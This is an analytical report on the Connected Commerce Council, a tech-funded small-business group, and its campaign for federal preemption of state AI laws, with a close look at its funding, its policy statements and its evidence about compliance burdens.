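# The Connected Commerce Council's Advocacy for Federal Preemption of State AI Laws

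## What 3C is and what preemption would do

The Connected Commerce Council (3C) is a nonprofit organization in Washington, D.C., that speaks for small businesses on technology policy. Since 2025 it has asked for a single federal law on artificial intelligence to override state AI laws, arguing that small firms cannot afford to follow fifty sets of rules. Google and Amazon have funded 3C, and both companies build AI systems of the kind that state laws regulate. These funders stand to gain from preemption whether or not small firms do, so although 3C's argument may still be right, its word alone is weak evidence of what small businesses want or what state laws cost them.

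### The organization and its money

The Connected Commerce Council (3C) registered in Washington on May 30, 2018, according to *Working the Refs*, a July 2021 article by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that investigates large technology companies. Its president, Jake Ward, had earlier co-founded the Application Developers Alliance, a trade group whose members included Google and Facebook. Ward still chairs the board. Rob Retzlaff, a former insurance account executive, runs 3C as executive director and spoke for it as recently as December 2, 2026. 3C's website gives its goal as "to promote small businesses' access to essential digital technologies and tools", which includes coaching as well as policy work. The board also includes people who run small businesses, such as the chief executive of a Missouri plumbing company and the founder of a jewelry business in Charleston.

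3C's list of known backers has shrunk. The Tech Transparency Project's *Plumbers, Pub-Keepers and Notaries* recorded that in July 2019 3C had a "Partner Council" of Amazon, Facebook, Google and the payments company Square, which gave what 3C called "general support". The same four companies were on 3C's website two years later, but by March 2022 only Google and Amazon remained. 3C spokesman Chris Grimm confirmed this to CNBC, whose story BizFocusHub reposted as *A grassroots activist group of small business owners was bankrolled by Google*. The Tech Transparency Project had by then called 3C little more than a front for the platforms. Ward rejected that description in a Washington Post story that the Daily Herald reprinted: "We are not, and will not work for, Big Tech."

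3C's tax filings show totals but not donors' names, so it is harder to tell who funds the group in 2026. The latest filing, on ProPublica's *Connected Commerce Council* page, covers the year to March 2025. 3C took in $3.39 million that year, 98.5% of it from contributions, and spent $5.2 million. Its revenue peaked at $10.1 million three years earlier, when it was also campaigning against antitrust bills aimed at the large platforms.

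The same filing, in the more detailed copy at Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit tax data, gives an idea of what sort of organization this is. 3C reported one employee, Retzlaff, at $400,000. Most of the work went to outside firms: five contractors received about $4.4 million between them, including $2.9 million to RXN Group for marketing and communications. 3C calls itself a membership organization, but it entered all its contributions on the form's catch-all line, with nothing left over for membership dues, and it answered no when the form asked whether members elect the board. So the small firms in its network appear neither to pay dues nor to choose who runs it. (How many such firms there are is in dispute, since Politico's *Group backed by tech giants claims thousands of members* found many on the published list who had never heard of 3C.)

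These figures stop just as the AI campaign begins, so the filing cannot show what the preemption campaign cost or who funded it. The financial year closed about two weeks after 3C sent the federal government its comments on a planned AI strategy, and before the House took up the proposal to halt state AI laws.

### How a federal statute overrides state law

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, under which a valid act of Congress prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can leave courts to decide which state laws conflict, or it can specify in the statute which ones are displaced, as the SECURE Data Act, a 2026 privacy bill, would do. TechInformed's *Fragmented AI and privacy rules may slow small business AI adoption* reports that the bill would forbid any state to "prescribe,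 maintain, or enforce" a law related to its provisions. States could not pass new laws of this kind or keep existing ones, and state attorneys general could not sue under them.

The effect of preemption depends largely on which state laws Congress covers. A clause covering every state law "related to" AI would displace far more than one limited to, say, safety testing of large models. Congress can also set a floor and let states go further, as it does with the minimum wage. The Connected Commerce Council (3C) wants something closer to a ceiling. In autumn 2025 it asked for "a single, federal AI policy framework to preempt state laws". With only a federal floor, businesses would still have to check state rules.

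A president cannot preempt state AI laws alone, because an executive order directs only the executive branch and leaves state laws in force. President Trump issued an executive order on these laws on December 11, 2025. According to an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome and to withhold certain broadband grants from states that had them.

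Each of these tools depends on the courts, the states, or Congress. A lawsuit succeeds only if a court agrees that the state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Withholding a grant gives a state a reason to repeal its law but does not repeal it, and the Supreme Court limits how much financial pressure the federal government may put on states. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Federal agencies can preempt state laws by regulation, but only with power that Congress has already given them. The statute that the commission's chairman had suggested using covers state laws that block telecommunications services, and applying it to state laws on hiring software would require an ambitious reading.

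Morrison Foerster therefore advised companies to keep working toward compliance with state AI laws. Supporters of the order also saw the gap. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called on Congress to make the policy permanent in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025), published the day the order came out. In March 2026 the White House released its "National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", a proposal for legislation. The Connected Commerce Council's 2026 policy site, *AI at Work*, still refers to "the absence of comprehensive federal legislation".

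### Moratorium and national framework

Congress can preempt state AI laws in two different ways, and the debate often confuses them. A moratorium stops states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed period and need not replace those laws with anything. A national framework is a federal law that sets its own rules and overrides the states' rules on the same matters. The moratorium proposed in 2025, which the Senate rejected, would originally have lasted ten years. Richards (2025), a policy director at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, defended it as time for Congress to write a unified framework.

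The difference also has legal consequences. Under the anti-commandeering doctrine, Congress may regulate people and businesses but may not give orders to state legislatures. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in 2018 to strike down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. Morrison Foerster notes that some critics argue a bare ban on state AI regulation would fail for the same reason. A framework that places duties on companies is easier to defend. Congress can try to avoid the problem by making the moratorium a condition of federal money, but a state could then refuse the money and keep its law.

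For example, a furniture shop hiring remote customer-service staff might use bought software to rank applications from three other states. One state (the "notice state") requires employers to tell applicants that software is ranking them. Another (the "testing state") requires a yearly check of the software for bias. The third has no AI law, and neither does the shop's home state. In this example, each law protects the state's own residents, and the shop is too large for any small-business exemption.

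| Arrangement | Applicant from the notice state | Applicant from the testing state | Applicant from the state with no AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws stand | Shop must tell the applicant | Shop must check for bias | No AI rule |
| Executive order alone | Same, unless a court blocks the law or the state repeals it | Same, unless a court blocks the law or the state repeals it | No AI rule |
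| Moratorium | No enforceable AI rule until it ends | No enforceable AI rule until it ends | No AI rule |
| National framework requiring notice only | Shop must tell the applicant | Shop must tell the applicant; no bias check | Shop must tell the applicant |

Ordinary law against hiring discrimination would normally still apply in every row, since it does not single out AI. The AI-specific rules on top of it differ from row to row. If state laws stand, the shop has two rules to learn, and it may find it easiest to give every applicant both the notice and the benefit of the bias check. This is the mechanism behind Trump's complaint, quoted by Morrison Foerster, that "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules". A moratorium removes both duties, but the shop would still have reason to remember them, because the state laws can come back when the period ends.

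The last row shows that preemption can add duties as well as remove them. The framework spares the shop the bias check but requires it to notify applicants who had no right to a notice before, including those in its home state. If Congress had chosen the bias check as the national rule instead, a shop that recruited only at home would have gone from having no AI duty to having a fairly expensive one. Uniformity reduces the cost of finding out what the rules are, but whether it also reduces the cost of following them depends on what Congress writes.

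### Developers and deployers

The furniture shop did not build its ranking software, so AI law calls it a deployer, a firm that uses an AI system on customers, applicants or staff. The software company is the developer. Most small businesses involved with AI are deployers. Lawmakers often give the two groups different duties. SOMO's *The United States*, a Dutch research organization's study of technology lobbying, describes California's Automated Decisions Safety Act, a bill that lobbyists fought in the 2025 session. It would have required developers to test their systems for discrimination and deployers to disclose that they were using them. Testing is clearly more work. The App Association, a trade group for small software firms that also wants a federal framework, likewise says the greatest burden comes from rules on how companies must build AI systems.

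Many state AI duties fall on developers, so preempting them would relieve small firms only indirectly. One of the businesses on 3C's *AI at Work* site is Sarah Wells Bags, a Virginia company that makes bags for breast pumps. It uses Google and Amazon tools, among others, to edit product photographs and improve its listings. If a state required developers to test such tools, Google and Amazon would have to do the testing. The bag company might still face higher prices or lose access to a feature that the developer withheld from that state, and 3C does argue that differing state requirements make AI tools less accessible to small firms. That argument depends on how large companies would respond to regulation, so it needs different evidence from a claim that the bag company must hire a lawyer.

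Some state rules do apply directly to deployers. On December 2, 2026, 3C and two New York business groups brought shop owners together with a state senator to discuss the One Fair Price Act, a bill against using personal data to set individual prices. The Connected Commerce Council's *Syracuse Small Businesses Urge Changes to the One Fair Price Act* (2026) reports that the owner of a seven-person manufacturer said automated discounts for shoppers who had abandoned their carts brought in about $30,000 a year. Participants worried that the bill might not protect such discounts, and asked who would be responsible for compliance when the tool came from Shopify or Amazon. The bill is about pricing rather than AI as such, but the question matters to any deployer, because the shop is responsible for a system it may be unable to inspect.

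### The same argument about privacy

Well before it turned to AI, 3C argued against a "patchwork", the preemption camp's word for differing state laws. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018. In January 2019, Ward and two leaders of an allied group, the Small Business Roundtable, published an opinion piece calling for one national privacy law. They wrote that small businesses "cannot afford to navigate a unique privacy regulation for each state". The Tech Transparency Project, which quotes the piece, points out that Google and Facebook were then lobbying for a federal law that could preempt California's. Retzlaff was still urging Congress to adopt a federal privacy standard in January 2026.

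The repetition is little evidence of motive, since an argument can be both sincere and convenient to a funder. It does show that the case for uniformity did not begin with a study of AI laws. The privacy version also had a weakness, because California's act originally left out a great many small businesses. It covered only businesses that had more than $25 million in annual revenue, handled data from at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices, or earned half their revenue from selling personal data. A small shop with a busy website could still reach the 50,000 threshold.

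The Connected Commerce Council's call for one national law has not meant support for every federal bill that would create one. In 2026 its home page featured an opinion piece against a Massachusetts privacy proposal by someone whose family runs an African foods shop in Randolph. The writer recalled also objecting to the American Privacy Rights Act, a federal bill that would have overridden most state privacy laws, on the grounds that it overregulated how the shop could use data.

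## What 3C asked the federal government to do

In each of its main statements on AI policy since March 2025, 3C has asked for a federal law that overrides state AI laws, but it has said much less about what that law should require. It appears to have taken no public position on the 2025 moratorium or on the AI preemption proposals that the White House and members of Congress put forward in 2026. In the same period, it endorsed two other federal bills by name, one on AI training and one on privacy.

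### The March 2025 comment

3C first set out its requests in *3C's Response* (2025) on March 15, 2025, when the White House was collecting comments for its planned AI strategy, the AI Action Plan. It asked for AI training for small businesses, provided jointly by government agencies, universities and technology companies; light regulation; and a federal "AI privacy framework" that would supersede state laws. 3C called the framework perhaps the most important of the three.

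3C warned against regulating every AI application as high-risk, saying that small firms mostly use AI for low-risk work such as marketing and customer service. It wanted lawmakers to focus on "sensitive contexts such as healthcare, finance, and law enforcement". It also asked regulators not to make every user of an AI model liable for the model's flaws. This may have been the most useful request in the comment for a deployer like the furniture shop.

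Some other requests would mainly help AI developers. 3C wanted privacy rules to focus on what AI systems produce rather than the data that goes into them. It also favored a copyright policy based on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, so that companies could keep training models on published material. Google and Amazon, which train such models, would benefit directly, while small firms would benefit only through cheaper or better tools.

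The term "AI privacy framework" was also narrower than what 3C seemed to want. Privacy law governs personal data, but many state AI rules concern other things, such as testing software for bias. Taken literally, the request would have left those rules alone. 3C probably meant something broader, because it said that without a federal framework, AI compliance in general would be too complex and costly for small firms.

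### The moratorium

Two months later the House took up a much blunter measure, a moratorium on state AI laws that Republicans had put into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's large tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems, as quoted in a letter to Congress from the association NAIA. The House approved the bill on May 22, 2025 by 215 votes to 214, according to *No AI Moratorium for Now, but What Comes Next?*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles.

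The Senate could not adopt the House text unchanged because it was using budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass a bill but, under the Byrd Rule, limits the bill to budget matters. A plain ban on enforcing state laws has little to do with the budget, so senators made the moratorium a condition of federal money tied to the government's broadband program.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led this effort. His version created an optional $500 million program for states, and states that joined would have to pause their AI rules. The committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* says these states could keep laws that apply to all technologies, such as those on privacy and children's safety online. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version.

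Opponents in both parties still objected, partly over children's safety and people's rights to their own likeness. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, reached a deal with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years. The Consumer Choice Center welcomed the deal in *Blackburn-Cruz ‘AI Moratorium’ compromise is a win for tech consumers*, but it did not hold. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, and Trump signed the bill without it three days later.

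3C appears to have said nothing in public for or against the moratorium. U.S. Black Chambers (2025), an association of Black business chambers, published a small-business letter in favor of the ten-year version, and 3C is not among its seven signatories. It is also absent from the eleven supporters whom the Senate Commerce Committee quoted, who included the National Retail Federation and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Connected Commerce Council's *Press Releases* page lists nine items from July 2 to November 24, 2025, and none is about the moratorium. Three are about court cases against Google or Meta. (These releases are weak evidence, since a group with a view on the moratorium would normally have published it before the vote.)

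3C's support for a national framework does not settle the question either. A supporter of a framework could have welcomed the pause as time to write one, as Richards of the U.S. Chamber did, or worried that pausing the state laws would reduce the pressure on Congress to act.

### The autumn reply to the White House

By autumn 2025, preemption was 3C's top request. On September 26, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on rules that hold back AI, with a deadline of October 27. 3C's reply, *RFI Response*, is undated but almost certainly comes from those weeks. It made only two requests, that the government adopt a federal framework preempting state laws and that it avoid overly burdensome regulation.

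The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked for citations to federal statutes and regulations that were hindering AI. 3C did not really answer the question. It cited no federal laws or regulations and wrote mostly about the states, where it said lawmakers had introduced nearly 1,000 AI bills that year. Its main example was Colorado's rules on résumé-screening software.

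3C also left out its March request for training and its suggestion that regulators focus on sensitive uses. Instead it argued that small businesses should not face extra rules merely for using AI in "standard, legal business activities". This principle is much broader. A lawmaker could have accepted the March approach and still argued that hiring is a sensitive use, like healthcare or finance, and needs its own AI rules. Under the autumn principle, ranking job applicants is a standard and legal activity, so the furniture shop would owe its applicants nothing extra for using software to do it.

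3C also changed the framework's name in part of its reply. In the body, it asked for a federal "AI policy framework", which could cover any state AI law, but its numbered list kept the narrower term "AI privacy framework". 3C did not explain the difference and may not have intended one.

The lack of a training request is probably weak evidence of 3C's priorities, because the office had asked about regulation. 3C pursued training separately, endorsing the AI for Mainstreet Act on November 18. Under the bipartisan bill, the Small Business Administration's local advice centers would help firms evaluate and use AI tools. 3C repeated its support on January 9, 2026, after Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced the bill in the Senate. 3C's case for the bill did not depend on overriding state laws.

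### The December 2025 order

In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, and he issued an executive order on December 11. Retzlaff responded four days later in the Connected Commerce Council's *3C Responds to Executive Order on National AI Policy* (2025). He called the order's intention "positive" but said 3C's members would keep pushing for legislation "that Congress must pass". This was fair, since the order left state AI laws in force.

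Retzlaff did not say what the national rules should require or whether 3C supported the order's methods, which included suing states and withholding broadband grants from them. He promised that a federal framework would "eliminate the cost and confusion" of conflicting state laws. It would do so only if Congress overrode all the state AI rules that small firms face.

Trump's order gave several agencies until March 11, 2026 to act. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, only the Justice Department met the deadline, by setting up its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9.

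### The White House framework

In the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 20, 2026), the Trump administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their general laws against fraud and their general protections for children and consumers, as well as control over where data centers go and how their own agencies use AI. But they could not regulate AI development, penalize developers when someone else uses a model unlawfully, or "unduly burden" the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it.

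This last limit closely resembles the principle in 3C's autumn reply. The White House also proposed grants, tax incentives and technical help for small businesses adopting AI, similar to 3C's training request from March 2025. The framework is a fairly good match for what 3C had asked for, though this does not show that 3C influenced the White House.

How much the framework would help a small deployer depends on how courts interpret the word "unduly". If Congress copied the limit into law, a court might uphold the notice state's rule because the furniture shop can easily tell applicants about its ranking software, but strike down the testing state's rule because it found a yearly bias check too heavy a burden. 3C has said small businesses need certainty, but the shop would have to wait for litigation to learn which rules still applied.

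The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) applauded the framework on the day of its release, but 3C does not appear to have responded. In a May 4 statement, *3C Celebrates Small Business Advocacy During National Small Business Week* (Connected Commerce Council, 2026), Retzlaff urged lawmakers to listen to business owners about AI and privacy proposals but did not mention the framework or preemption.

### The bills in Congress

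Lawmakers' own proposals would have preempted less. In March, Blackburn released a draft that would override state laws only where they conflict with it. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *Congress Takes Aim at AI* (Clary and Szewczyk, 2026), it would preempt state regulation of AI *development* for three years. In exchange, certain AI companies would have to test their systems for safety, submit to independent audits and publish reports.

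Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold only very large AI projects reach. As introduced, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

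Neither House proposal would do much for the small firms in 3C's argument. A rule that makes the furniture shop notify job applicants governs the use of AI, so a law that preempts only rules on AI development would probably leave it in place. Even if Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the shop would still have had to follow the same state hiring rules.

The bill has since moved further from what 3C wants. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on November 29 that the full text was not yet public. Congress has still not enacted AI preemption in any form, and any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to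 start again in a House that Democrats will control.

3C seems not to have commented on the June draft or on the FRONTIER Act, though it took positions on two other bills that month. On June 3, the day before the draft came out, it backed a federal privacy bill in the Connected Commerce Council's *3C Endorses SECURE Data Act* (2026). Retzlaff praised the bill because it would supersede state privacy laws, and he told Congress to "move swiftly". A week later, he attacked an antitrust bill aimed at large technology companies in the Connected Commerce Council's *3C Expresses Disappointment at AICOA's Reintroduction* (2026).

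3C may have ignored the AI draft because it offered small businesses so little, or because it would have subjected Google's AI lab to regular audits, which a group with Google's funding might have been reluctant to endorse. No direct evidence supports either explanation. 3C's endorsement of the SECURE Data Act shows that it is willing to back a preemption bill by name when it likes the terms. The act is not a general AI law, but it is the closest thing in Congress to the "privacy framework" in 3C's first comment.

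### The 2026 playbook

3C returned to AI preemption in July 2026 with a policy playbook, which it promotes on its *AI at Work* site. The site lists five guidelines, headed consistency, proportionality, flexibility, accessibility and innovation. In the first, 3C asks for a "unified national AI framework" that preempts state rules. The table compares the guidelines with 3C's three earlier statements.

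| 3C document | Federal law requested | Lighter rules for low-risk uses | Help for small businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 comment | "AI privacy framework" that supersedes state laws | Yes, with regulation focused on areas such as healthcare and finance | Training in how to use AI |
| Autumn 2025 reply | "AI policy framework" that preempts state laws | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| December 2025 statement | National AI legislation from Congress | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
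| July 2026 guidelines | "Unified national AI framework" that preempts state rules | Yes, with rules in proportion to actual risks | Clear guidance on how to comply |

The guidelines return to the idea that rules should depend on risk but omit the examples from March 2025, which makes them harder to apply. Almost everyone in the debate, including supporters of the state laws that 3C opposes, could agree that AI rules should be proportionate. They disagree over which uses are risky enough to regulate, and 3C's guidelines do not specify whether hiring is one of them.

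3C's guideline that rules should change as AI does is also in tension with its guideline that one national framework should replace state rules. If Congress preempts the states, only Congress, or an agency it empowers, can update the rules. Congress has been slow to pass any AI law, and the White House framework advises against creating a new federal body to write AI rules. A national framework could still be flexible if Congress gave existing agencies enough power, but 3C's guidelines don't specify who would update the rules.

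3C's public work that autumn was mostly about issues other than preemption. In September it commented on a Federal Trade Commission policy on personalized pricing. The Connected Commerce Council's *3C Urges FTC to Protect Small Businesses’ Access to Digital Pricing* (2026) asked the agency to protect small firms' access to pricing and promotional tools. On October 21, 3C held an AI workshop for shop owners in Chicago, followed by a discussion about talking to lawmakers. An Illinois state representative addressed the group. The Connected Commerce Council's *3C Brings Chicago Small Businesses Together for AI Workshop and Advocacy Conversation* (2026) quotes Retzlaff saying that small business owners "shouldn't be an afterthought" in AI debates, but does not call for preemption.

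In February, Retzlaff had asked both Congress and state legislatures to write "smart legislation" on data and AI (Connected Commerce Council, *New Study Reveals Small-Business Enthusiasm for AI*, 2026). That request is compatible with wanting Congress to override the states, because state laws will apply until Congress acts and 3C has reason to influence them in the meantime.

### Lobbying filings

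Federal lobbying records contain little evidence of a campaign for AI preemption. 3C paid a Washington firm, the Majority Group, $205,000 to lobby in the last quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, a site that summarizes lobbying disclosures. Trump issued his executive order that quarter, and 3C most likely submitted its autumn reply then too. Legis1 calls the sum typical for 3C, but it is above the average of about $143,000 per filing implied by the site's own total of $4.3 million over 30 filings since 2019. The money covered all of 3C's issues, so it is impossible to tell how much was spent on AI.

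Legis1 lists two AI bills for 3C, the AI for Mainstreet Act and the AI-WISE Act, both of which would help small businesses adopt AI. The other bills it lists deal with app stores, digital advertising, children's online safety and the liability of internet platforms. None is an AI preemption bill. Legis1 describes a single national AI standard as part of a good outcome for 3C, but this is the site's own commentary, not part of the filings.

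3C's lobbyists may still have raised preemption. Lobbyists must report the issues they work on, but they can describe them in general terms, and the Majority Group's entry in the U.S. Senate database describes 3C's business as "Small business technology issues". The lobbyists could not have listed the White House framework or either of the Obernolte–Trahan proposals for the last quarter of 2025, because all three came later. These filings also don't cover marketing and other appeals to the public, on which 3C has spent much more.

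## Whether state AI laws burden small businesses as 3C says

State AI laws put some costs on small businesses, but 3C has not shown that the costs are as heavy as it claims. Its main example is an audit rule that it attributes to Colorado, but the rule closely matches a California bill that never became law. Its survey shows that many owners worry about costs, but does not show what any state law has cost them. A better case for 3C's view would start with more routine burdens, such as the notices employers must send and how often states change their rules.

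### The argument and its evidence

The Connected Commerce Council made its argument most fully in its autumn 2025 reply to the White House. The table separates that argument into individual claims because each needs a different kind of evidence.

| 3C's claim | Evidence that would support it | What 3C offers |
|---|---|---|
| Even the smallest firms operate across state lines, so many states' laws reach them | Whom each law covers and what triggers it | An assertion |
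| Firms must track 50 different state laws | A count of laws in force that bind ordinary deployers | Counts of bills introduced and laws adopted |
| Tracking and audits cost more than small firms can pay | What firms have spent on compliance | The Colorado example |
| Developers pass on their own compliance costs | Prices before and after a rule | Predictions of higher prices |
| Small firms drop AI and lose ground to large ones | AI use in states with and without such rules | A survey of what owners would do |

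The claim about developers' prices could be true even if no state law applied to small deployers. The other claims depend on state laws applying to small firms, and selling across state lines often isn't enough for that. Colorado's 2024 act, for example, put its main duties on firms whose AI was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident, in one of eight fields that included jobs, loans, housing and insurance. A shop that sold sofas to Coloradans and used AI to edit its product photographs would not have made such a decision, but the furniture shop that ranks job applicants would have if one of them lived in Colorado.

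### The Colorado example

In its reply, 3C said that Colorado had adopted rules with serious costs for "even the smallest businesses". It wrote that a firm that used AI to screen more than 2,000 résumés in a year "would have to pay for expensive third-party audits". It said the developer of the screening tool would also have to be audited and would raise its prices.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required a deployer to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the software, run a risk-management program, and complete an impact assessment at least once a year, which it could write itself or hire someone to write. The deployer also had to tell applicants about the software before making a decision. If it rejected them, it had to explain why and let them correct wrong data and appeal. Developers had to give deployers the documentation they needed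 to meet these requirements. None of these duties began at 2,000 résumés or required an outside audit.

The act also exempted many small firms from its most expensive requirements. Certain deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need a risk program, an impact assessment or website notices, according to Workforce Bulletin, an employment law blog. A summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, lists the other conditions for the exemption: the firm could not train the system on its own data, had to use it as the developer intended, and had to make certain information about the impact assessment available to consumers. These firms still had to notify applicants and handle appeals.

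3C's example fits California's AB 1018 much better. This bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, covered software that makes or helps make important decisions about people. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025), the July 3, 2025 version would have required an outside audit of any deployer whose software affected more than 6,000 people in three years. Developers would also have needed an outside auditor.

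| | 3C's "Colorado" example | Colorado SB 24-205 | California AB 1018, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 2,000 résumés a year | None by number of applicants | Over 6,000 people in three years |
| Outside audit of the deployer | Yes | No | Yes, above the threshold |
| Outside audit of the developer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Not applicable | Replaced before it took effect | Not enacted |

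3C probably mixed up the two states. It was campaigning against California's AB 1018 that summer, and its website hosts a letter that 21 California business owners signed on August 25, 2025 (Connected Commerce Council, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems*, 2025). But the example overstates the California rule too. A firm that screened 2,500 people in one busy year and 1,000 in each of the next two would have stayed well under the threshold of 6,000, and a deployer above it would have had until the end of 2029 to complete its first audit.

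Legislators may have removed the audit rule for deployers before 3C wrote to the White House. Successive summaries on CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026) suggest that they did so during the 2025 session. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that Bauer-Kahan then held the bill back on September 12, the day before adjournment. She revived it in August 2026 without the third-party audits, according to *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) by OCBC, a business group that still opposed the bill. CalMatters lists no action after August 30, when the bill was waiting for a Senate vote with one day left in the session.

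Colorado's act never took effect either. The state postponed it from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It keeps duties on notice, recordkeeping and human review. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the law starts on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

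Besides the law that it misdescribed, 3C gave one example in its reply to the White House, a proposal to make developers list every copyrighted work they used to train a model. 3C named no state, but the description resembles California's AB 412. According to CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, that bill passed the Assembly and then missed a deadline in the Senate, so it seems to have stalled.

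### Bills, laws and the firms they bind

3C's figure of nearly 1,000 AI bills in 2025 was similar to that of Richards of the U.S. Chamber, who had already counted over a thousand by early June. Bill counts reflect legislators' interest in AI, but businesses only have to comply with bills that become law. On its 2026 policy site, 3C more usefully reports both bills and laws for 2025, with over 1,000 bills introduced and nearly 100 laws adopted in 38 states, or roughly one law for every ten bills.

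3C does not estimate how many of those laws apply to an ordinary small business that uses AI. California's 2026 session gives some idea, since California regulates AI more actively than almost any other state. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) groups the main bills by subject. Many of them concern health care providers or companion chatbots, not businesses like a furniture shop.

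A few could apply to the shop if it had staff or customers in California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on September 30, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The law forbids employers to rely solely on software when they discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate the result and the employee must receive a notice. Legislators also passed bills on computer-generated people in advertisements, workplace tools that read employees' emotions, and customer-service chatbots.

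Each of these rules applies only to a particular use of AI. An owner who personally decides whom to fire and puts no computer-generated people in advertisements would have nothing to do under the first two. The owner would still have to find out that the rules exist and don't apply, which is a real burden, though a much smaller one than an audit.

### What 3C's survey measured

3C's main evidence that small firms would give up AI comes from a survey by RXN, which 3C also pays for marketing and communications. According to 3C's *The Digital Advantage for Small Businesses*, RXN surveyed 4,004 business leaders online between November 7 and December 5, 2025. All of them helped make decisions for firms with fewer than 500 full-time employees. That limit includes companies with several hundred employees, which may well have a lawyer, as well as the tiny firms that 3C's argument is about.

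3C reports a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points, about what a purely random sample of that size would give. It weighted the answers to match known features of American businesses. Neither the margin of error nor the weighting fully accounts for the possibility that owners who answer online surveys are more enthusiastic about software than owners who don't.

The survey's wording matters more than its sampling. In its February 2026 release, the Connected Commerce Council reported that 59% of small and medium-sized businesses would be forced to abandon AI tools "if costs or regulatory burdens increased". An owner who would cancel a subscription because the vendor doubled its price would count toward the 59%, even if no state had passed an AI law. The figure also doesn't specify how large the increase would have to be. People are often poor at predicting how they would react to a price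 rise, and many would probably keep paying.

3C also reported that 71% of leaders preferred a national data privacy law to a patchwork of state laws. Leaders who want one privacy law may well want one AI law too, but the result does not measure support for preempting rules on hiring software. The leaders also said that a national law shouldn't overregulate data collection.

3C's figures for how many small firms use AI differ widely:

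- 48% in late 2023, from an earlier RXN survey of 2,000 leaders, reported in the Connected Commerce Council's *New Study Finds Small Business Leaders Eager to Add Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024). This counted the voice assistants Siri and Alexa and the writing aid Grammarly as AI tools.
- 95%, which 3C's technology policy fellow, Nguyen, in *AI, Small Businesses, and Policymakers’ Challenge*, attributed to 3C's "recent research".
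- 53%, on the 2026 policy site, as the share that "have adopted" AI tools.

The U.S. Census Bureau, which regularly surveys businesses of all sizes, found that only about 5% were using AI in early 2024. It asked a much narrower question, whether the firm had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. Use has grown a lot since then, and neither definition is wrong. But asking Alexa for the weather is unlikely to bring a business under any state's AI hiring law, so the broad definition makes the group at risk look far larger than it is.

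The 53% adoption figure is also hard to reconcile with the 59%, because 59% of small firms cannot abandon AI if only 53% have adopted it. Perhaps 3C asked only firms that use AI about abandoning it, or counted owners who would drop plans to adopt it. In the winter survey, 53% was also the share of leaders who called AI tools critical to their success, so 3C may have mislabeled that result as an adoption rate on its policy site.

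### What compliance costs

Neither 3C's reply to the White House nor its AB 1018 letter puts a dollar figure on compliance. Its allies offer figures, mostly for California. Crenshaw, a U.S. Chamber official, cites a projection that a California privacy regulator's rule on algorithms will cost businesses over half a billion dollars. That total covers businesses of every size, and the rule falls under the state's Consumer Privacy Act, whose thresholds leave out many small businesses.

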